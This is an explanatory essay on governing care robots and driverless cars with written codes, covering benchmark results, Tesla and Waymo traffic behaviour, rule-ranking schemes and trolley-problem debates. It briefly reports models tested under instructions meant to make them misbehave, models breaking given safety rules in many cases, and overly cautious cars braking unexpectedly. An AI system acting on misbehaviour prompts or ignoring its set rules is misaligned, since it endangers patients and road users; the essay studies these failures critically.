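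The votes also tend to cover the easier moral questions. For the science-fiction benchmark, the researchers used human votes as the correct answers only where the voters reached a consensus. That left 264 of the model's more than 53,000 answers, covering 51 questions. On these, a constitution raised agreement with the voters from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent, and from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent when the model was under instructions meant to make it misbehave. These are good results, and the second suggests that a constitution can help a robot to resist bad orders. But people were badly split over how far a care robot should go when Annie refuses her medicine. Such a test would leave out questions like that, so a model could score highly on it and still be no help with cases that a nurse would find difficult.

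Votes do not show that the voters are right, since a panel from a segregated hospital might have given high marks to a robot that enforced segregation. Someone still has to ask who voted and whether patients would have voted the same way.

A model may also answer a question correctly and then do something else. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark. One scenario, from a real hospital report, concerns a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, say how serious it would be, and then judge whether pointing at the child and telling the grandmother would reduce the danger. Five people answered each question, and the researchers again dropped the scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

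Another part of the test gave models written rules about a robot's body. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and must leave heavier things alone. The model then had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Pointing to a forbidden object counted as breaking the rule.

| Task | Result, September 2025 |
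|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how serious an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Obey a written rule when pointing at objects | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The last row matters most for governing a robot with a written code. The models were given the rule, and even the best one broke it more than a third of the time. Many of the mistakes probably came from misjudging the objects rather than ignoring the rule, since a model has to estimate from a picture whether a box weighs 9 kilograms or 12, but either kind of mistake could hurt a patient.

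The models also did worse with videos than with text. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 per cent lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 per cent lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only modestly. Asked to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of videos, though even half a second is a long time when somebody is falling off a ladder.

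Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to what a robot could do now. Jindal and colleagues also found that a fairly small amount of training helps. They used 200 examples of pictures with rules to teach a model to list the objects, check each one against the rule and only then answer. The trained model broke fewer rules than any other model they tested, and its written reasoning became about half as long. A hospital that buys a robot could reasonably ask the manufacturer to train it the same way on the hospital's own rules.

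Robots are also becoming more capable. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. According to *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026), it can control a humanoid's whole body as the robot walks, crouches and handles objects. A robot that can reach the top shelf of a medicine cupboard needs more rules than one that only rolls along a corridor.

Google DeepMind combines a constitution with other safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Some safeguards address the meaning of situations, some the robot's physical movements, and some the way people operate it. For the hospital's delivery robot, this means keeping the bumper that cuts the motors when it touches someone, regardless of how the AI model applies the rules.

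## When safety, custom and law conflict

A hospital can rewrite its delivery robot's rules if it finds a conflict in them. A company that runs driverless cars has less freedom, because legislatures write the traffic laws and other drivers set the customs of the road. Driverless cars are therefore a hard test for a code based on safety and social norms. The test is also fair, because regulators collect data on what the cars do and whom they hurt.

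### Rolling stops and speeding

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping if nobody else is around. Tesla once programmed its cars to do the same. It gave the details in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator.

From October 2020, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while a human supervises, could take a car through a junction with stop signs on every road into it at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. The owner had to switch the function on, and each of those roads had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to be moving slowly enough already, have a good view, and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

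Tesla had in effect turned a custom into a written rule, with more precautions than many people take. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function in all 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but this is weak evidence that the function was safe, because only a limited group of owners had the software at first.

The stricter legal rule is safer. Tesla's rule let the car skip the full stop only if it detected no pedestrians, so it would fail whenever the sensors missed someone. A car that always stops has a second chance to detect pedestrians, and it gives a child or a person with poor sight time to cross.

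Speeding is also common, but *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* points out that this does not make it right. By Bicchieri's definition, the rolling stop is closer to a habit than to a social norm, since most drivers who do it would keep doing it even if everyone else came to a full stop. Keeping up with fast traffic is closer to a norm, because the drivers behind expect it and may flash their lights at anyone who doesn't. A designer therefore has less reason to copy the rolling stop, since a full stop at an empty junction goes against nobody's expectations.

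| Situation | What the law requires | What many drivers do | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with nobody in sight | A full stop | Roll through slowly | A speed low enough to stop for somebody the driver has missed |
| Motorway where traffic exceeds the limit | Keeping to the limit | Keep up with the traffic | A lower speed, but not so low that other cars have to swerve |
| Street near a school with a 30 km/h limit | Keeping to the limit | Go somewhat faster | The limit, or less if children are near the kerb |
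| Truck blocking the lane beside a double yellow line | Staying behind the line, but also not obstructing traffic | Drive round the truck | Driving round it only if the other lane is clear |

Near the school, safety and law both count against the custom. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres. At 40 km/h, it is still moving at about 31 km/h after the same 9 metres, so it could kill a child the slower car would have just missed.

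Tesla's software has continued to break speed limits. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 cars that might not respond enough to changes in the speed limit or might fail to stop completely at stop signs. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla in October 2025 about a mode called "Mad Max" after social media reports that cars using it could exceed the limit. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a Belgian road safety group's test around Brussels. The software drove too fast in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to overtake cyclists where this was illegal. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition with a similar allegation about Tesla's robotaxis, supported by three videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

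A driver who chooses a faster mode also raises the risk to people outside the car, who have no access to the settings. The same problem arises if Annie's daughter decides how much of Annie's privacy the care robot should respect.

### Robotaxis that drive like locals

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used to have a reputation for polite driving. Its cars in San Francisco waited at junctions, and one passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. The cars have since become more assertive. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes one that set off from a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, and one that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front bumper.

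Some of this was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt busy streets. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line but must not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now drive round a stopped delivery truck, as a human would.

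The truck example supports following custom because the law gives contradictory instructions and most people agree on the sensible response, but it doesn't justify every local habit. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it, and no other traffic rule required the turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs, although a San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen one roll through.

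Waymo reported 100 million driverless miles in five American cities and 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Much of that record comes from years when the cars drove more timidly, so it can't show that assertive driving is equally safe.

Excessive caution can also be dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research finding that 58 per cent of the driverless car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The cars may have braked when human drivers expected them to keep moving. The law usually blames the driver behind, but passengers can still be injured, and they would probably prefer a car that brakes when other people expect it to.

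### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the taxi is 2 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up the 1.1 metres nearest the kerb, so overtaking within the lane would leave a gap of only 0.4 metres. Local law requires a gap of 1.5 metres. To leave that much, the taxi would have to cross the line by 1.1 metres, which the law also forbids. It can legally only wait until the road widens, about a minute later. Local drivers cross the line whenever the road ahead is clear.

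Programmers can rank the rules in the taxi's code by *strict priority*, as in Asimov's laws, so that a lower rule matters only when the higher ones leave more than one option. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless car company nuTonomy proposed a flexible version called a "rulebook", in which a company can rank some rules and leave others unranked until a regulator or the public has a view on them.

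Suppose the taxi is programmed to put safety first, then law, then custom. Crossing the line carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody, mostly in a head-on collision, and waiting carries a 1 in a million chance. If "safety" means the least possible risk, the taxi has to wait, but that standard would also prevent it from driving at all. The programmers therefore have to set a level of tolerable risk. If they set it at 1 in 50,000 for each manoeuvre, both options are safe enough and the law decides, so the taxi still waits. If they also rank custom above law, it crosses. The programmers have to choose the ranking and the risk level themselves, because the probabilities don't determine either.

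A strict ranking also puts the higher principle first, however much is at stake in the lower ones. The taxi would wait behind the cyclist for an hour, even with forty cars queued behind it, and some of the drivers would probably start to overtake on bends.

With a *weighted trade-off*, the programmers instead assign a penalty to every consideration, and the taxi chooses the option with the lowest total. The numbers here are only illustrative.

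| Cost | Wait behind | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of serious injury, at 1,000,000 points per injury | 1 | 10 |
| Delay, at 1 point per second | 60 | 0 |
| Breaking the law | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 61 | 30 |

The taxi crosses, but it would wait if the programmers set the penalty for breaking the law above 51 points. They have also decided, perhaps without noticing, that a million seconds of delay (about eleven and a half days) are as bad as one serious injury. A large fleet could save its passengers that much time in an afternoon. People who think a serious injury is far worse than that will want different weights, and measuring the road can't settle which weights are right.

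The Stanford engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton described both methods in 2015 in terms of a car's control software. A rule can be a constraint that the steering program may not break, which they compared to deontology, or a penalty that the program is designed to keep low, which they compared to consequentialism. Programmers therefore decide, for each traffic rule, whether enough convenience can outweigh it, even if they have never read any moral philosophy.

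The taxi could also *defer to a human*. In a Tesla with a supervising driver, the software could leave the decision to that driver, who is legally responsible anyway. But the driver needs time to decide. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, and some of these lane changes apparently gave the driver little warning or chance to intervene.

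A robotaxi has to request help from someone in a remote office, and it needs a rule for what to do until they answer. With the cyclist it can wait, but that means following the law by default. Waiting can also cause trouble on a larger scale, as when Waymo cars stopped on the roads after a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. The company said the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff, and that the outage had caused a surge in these requests.

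Even if the answer came promptly, the person in the office would still have to make the value judgement, and might base it on what drivers normally do. But a person can notice that this cyclist is wobbling or waving the taxi past, and the company can later ask that person to explain the decision.

Legislators can sometimes remove the conflict by writing an exception into the law. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less, if the road is clear. Overtaking a faster cyclist would keep the car on the wrong side of the road for longer, so some limit makes sense, though legislators could have chosen eight or twelve instead of ten.

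### Whether law can replace moral theory

The British rule lets designers program the car without deciding how much a cyclist's safety is worth, because Parliament and its officials have already decided that. Asaro's advice to start from legal responsibility relies on this, since the law already has ways to prevent harm without anyone first settling a moral dilemma. For example, under product liability law, a manufacturer that knows of a danger and neither removes it nor warns people may have to pay for the injuries.

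The law also keeps humans responsible, as Asaro wants, though it sometimes has to be updated first. When the police in San Bruno stopped the Waymo, they could only talk to an employee through the car's speaker, because California had no way to cite a car without a driver. Officers can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has to send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The department used to have little choice but to suspend or revoke a company's permit. According to the California State Assembly's account of the April 2026 rules, it can now also limit the number of cars, their hours or the roads they use.

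In November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. A department spokesman called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026), although Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The department could act on the risk without a theory of why endangering road workers is wrong.

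*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (Wright, 2019) gives a philosophical argument for relying on law. Immanuel Kant distinguished duties of right, which a state may enforce because they protect everyone's equal freedom, from duties of virtue, which it may not. A shopkeeper who keeps a contract only for fear of a lawsuit has fully met the legal duty. The ethical duty to keep promises also requires acting for the right reason, which no one can be forced to do.

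Wright thinks machines should follow only duties of right. These duties concern outward behaviour, so programmers can specify them precisely and a machine can comply without intentions or free will. This avoids Tonkens's objection to building moral agents. The restriction should also prevent paternalism. By Wright's standard, Fossa's robot should stop feeding the woman who has decided to stop eating, because her freedom limits what others may do to her, even out of kindness.

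This is a good argument for leaving Kantian virtue out of a taxi, but it still relies on moral theory. Wright holds Kant's principle that laws must respect equal freedom. Without some such principle, Wright could not object to an unjust law, such as one requiring segregated wards. People who write and criticise the law therefore need moral theory, even if a designer who only wants to know whether the taxi may cross the line can ignore it.

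The law also leaves gaps. Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford and Ford proposed to fill them with the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. Everyone on the road owes this duty to everyone else, including people who are breaking the rules. Under their proposal, a driverless car should obey traffic laws in ordinary circumstances but may break them to avoid a collision, provided it does not breach its duty of care to somebody else. For example, it may swerve over a solid line into an empty lane to avoid hitting a child, but not onto a pavement full of people.

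A duty of reasonable care is more useful than a list of traffic rules because it states the purpose of the rules. But someone has to decide what care is reasonable, and custom is relevant to that decision without settling it. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new safety devices. By the same reasoning, Tesla could not defend a rolling stop merely by proving that everybody does it.

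In 1947 Hand suggested a test. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. For the taxi, waiting behind the cyclist would cause 60 points of delay and avoid 9 points of expected injury. Overtaking would therefore not be negligent, leaving aside the solid line. The test is a weighted trade-off of the kind a consequentialist might program, so a designer who turns to law to avoid moral theory may still find some there. Courts do not apply the test mechanically, and many never mention it.

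### The trolley problem

Discussions of driverless cars often turn to a thought experiment that Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley, or tram, is about to kill five people. The driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. According to Wright, about 90 per cent of people say they would steer it onto the side track. In a later version by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a bystander on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path, and about 90 per cent say they would not push him.

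A consequentialist who counts only deaths has to treat the two cases alike. Wright explains the difference by giving law priority over ethics. The bystander has an enforceable duty not to kill the man and only an ethical duty to help the five. Even if the man ought to sacrifice himself, nobody may force him to. The driver faces a harder problem, having an enforceable duty not to kill the one and another not to kill the five.

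Wright argues that the state must not enforce contradictory duties, so it must revise the law until those duties are consistent. An everyday example is a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs, forbids them to stop outside military bases, and then puts up a stop sign outside a base. The authorities can change either rule, and drivers should follow the one that remains. Similarly, Wright thinks either answer to the driver's dilemma would be just, as long as a public authority adopts it by due process.

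Suppose five people are illegally crossing a motorway, and a driverless car can miss them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. Wright expects manufacturers to program the car to minimise what they have to pay. Where they are liable for every death regardless of fault, the car will swerve, since one death costs less than five. Where victims who were at fault can't recover damages, it will carry on and kill the five. Wright finds both results acceptable, but many people will be uneasy that who dies depends on which state the car is in. Under the duty of care as Gerdes and colleagues describe it, the car would brake as hard as it could and stay in its lane in both states, because the motorcyclist has done nothing wrong and is still owed the same care.

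Millions of people took part in an online experiment called the Moral Machine, and most wanted a car with failed brakes to spare the larger group. They also tended to prefer sparing the young over the old, the fit over the overweight, and people of high status over people of low status. Wright regards these preferences as largely irrelevant to what a car should do. A code that followed them would have majority support but would be unfair to people who are old or overweight, so consensus is a poor basis for a rule here.

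In what Kuipers calls the Deadly Dilemma, a car must either hit a pedestrian, perhaps a small child who has run into the street, or crash and harm its passengers. Designers lose somebody's trust either way. The public has reason to keep a car that sacrifices pedestrians off the roads, and few people will buy one that sacrifices its passengers.

Kuipers answers that such dilemmas are extremely rare, whereas near misses are common and usually have a third option, such as braking early. A car can learn from near misses by looking for an earlier moment when a different choice would have prevented the danger. A good driver slows down when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be chasing it, and a car that does the same avoids the dilemma. Kuipers adds that cars earn trust mostly in ordinary driving, by obeying traffic laws, signalling, taking turns and giving way.

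In October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in California knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying where it was would have prevented the dragging, so the taxi did not have to choose between two victims. Better sensors, or a rule against moving with somebody under the car, would have helped more than any theory about the trolley problem.

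Rare events add up in a large fleet. Suppose only one driver in a thousand ever faces a true dilemma, and each drives half a million miles in a lifetime. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year would then face about two a year. The cars will have to respond somehow, so their designers need a default. Braking hard and staying in the lane is a sensible one, and other road users can predict it.

### Small risks in ordinary driving

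Even if designers could avoid every dilemma of this kind, they would still have to decide who bears the remaining risk. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis overtakes cyclists ten million times a year on roads with oncoming trucks. If the taxis pass close to the cyclists, six cyclists and one passenger are seriously injured each year. If they pass half a metre further out, three cyclists and five passengers are. The risk on each trip is tiny and the taxi never has to choose a victim, but the programmers' choice of distance changes who is injured over the year.

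In 2019 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan called this the *statistical trolley dilemma*. They compared it to bull bars, metal bars on the front of some cars that protect the people inside but make collisions worse for pedestrians. Regulators restricted rigid bull bars because of their effects across many accidents, without claiming to know whom any particular bar would kill.

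Better sensors and earlier braking will probably reduce all these injuries together, as Kuipers could reply, but as long as any are left, the distance the taxis keep will affect who suffers them. Passing closer causes seven injuries in total instead of eight, so a consequentialist who counts only injuries would choose it. Others would accept the extra injury because the passengers, unlike the cyclists, benefit from the ride. A German government commission on driverless cars seems to have favoured the second view in 2017. It allowed programming that reduces injuries overall, but said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

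The same issue arises in ordinary decisions about speed. A car that drives at 40 km/h in a 30 km/h zone saves its passengers a few seconds, but most of the added danger falls on pedestrians. The speed limit already settles how that risk is shared, and a car that follows a local custom of speeding puts more of it back on pedestrians.

Some legislators require drivers to leave a gap of 1.5 metres when passing cyclists. This makes cyclists safer, but drivers must wait or move closer to oncoming traffic. Legislators could similarly limit how much risk a fleet of driverless cars may impose on people outside it. They would not need to agree on a moral theory first, but they would have to decide how many extra injuries overall they would accept for a fairer distribution of risk, and engineers can only estimate how many injuries each choice would cause.
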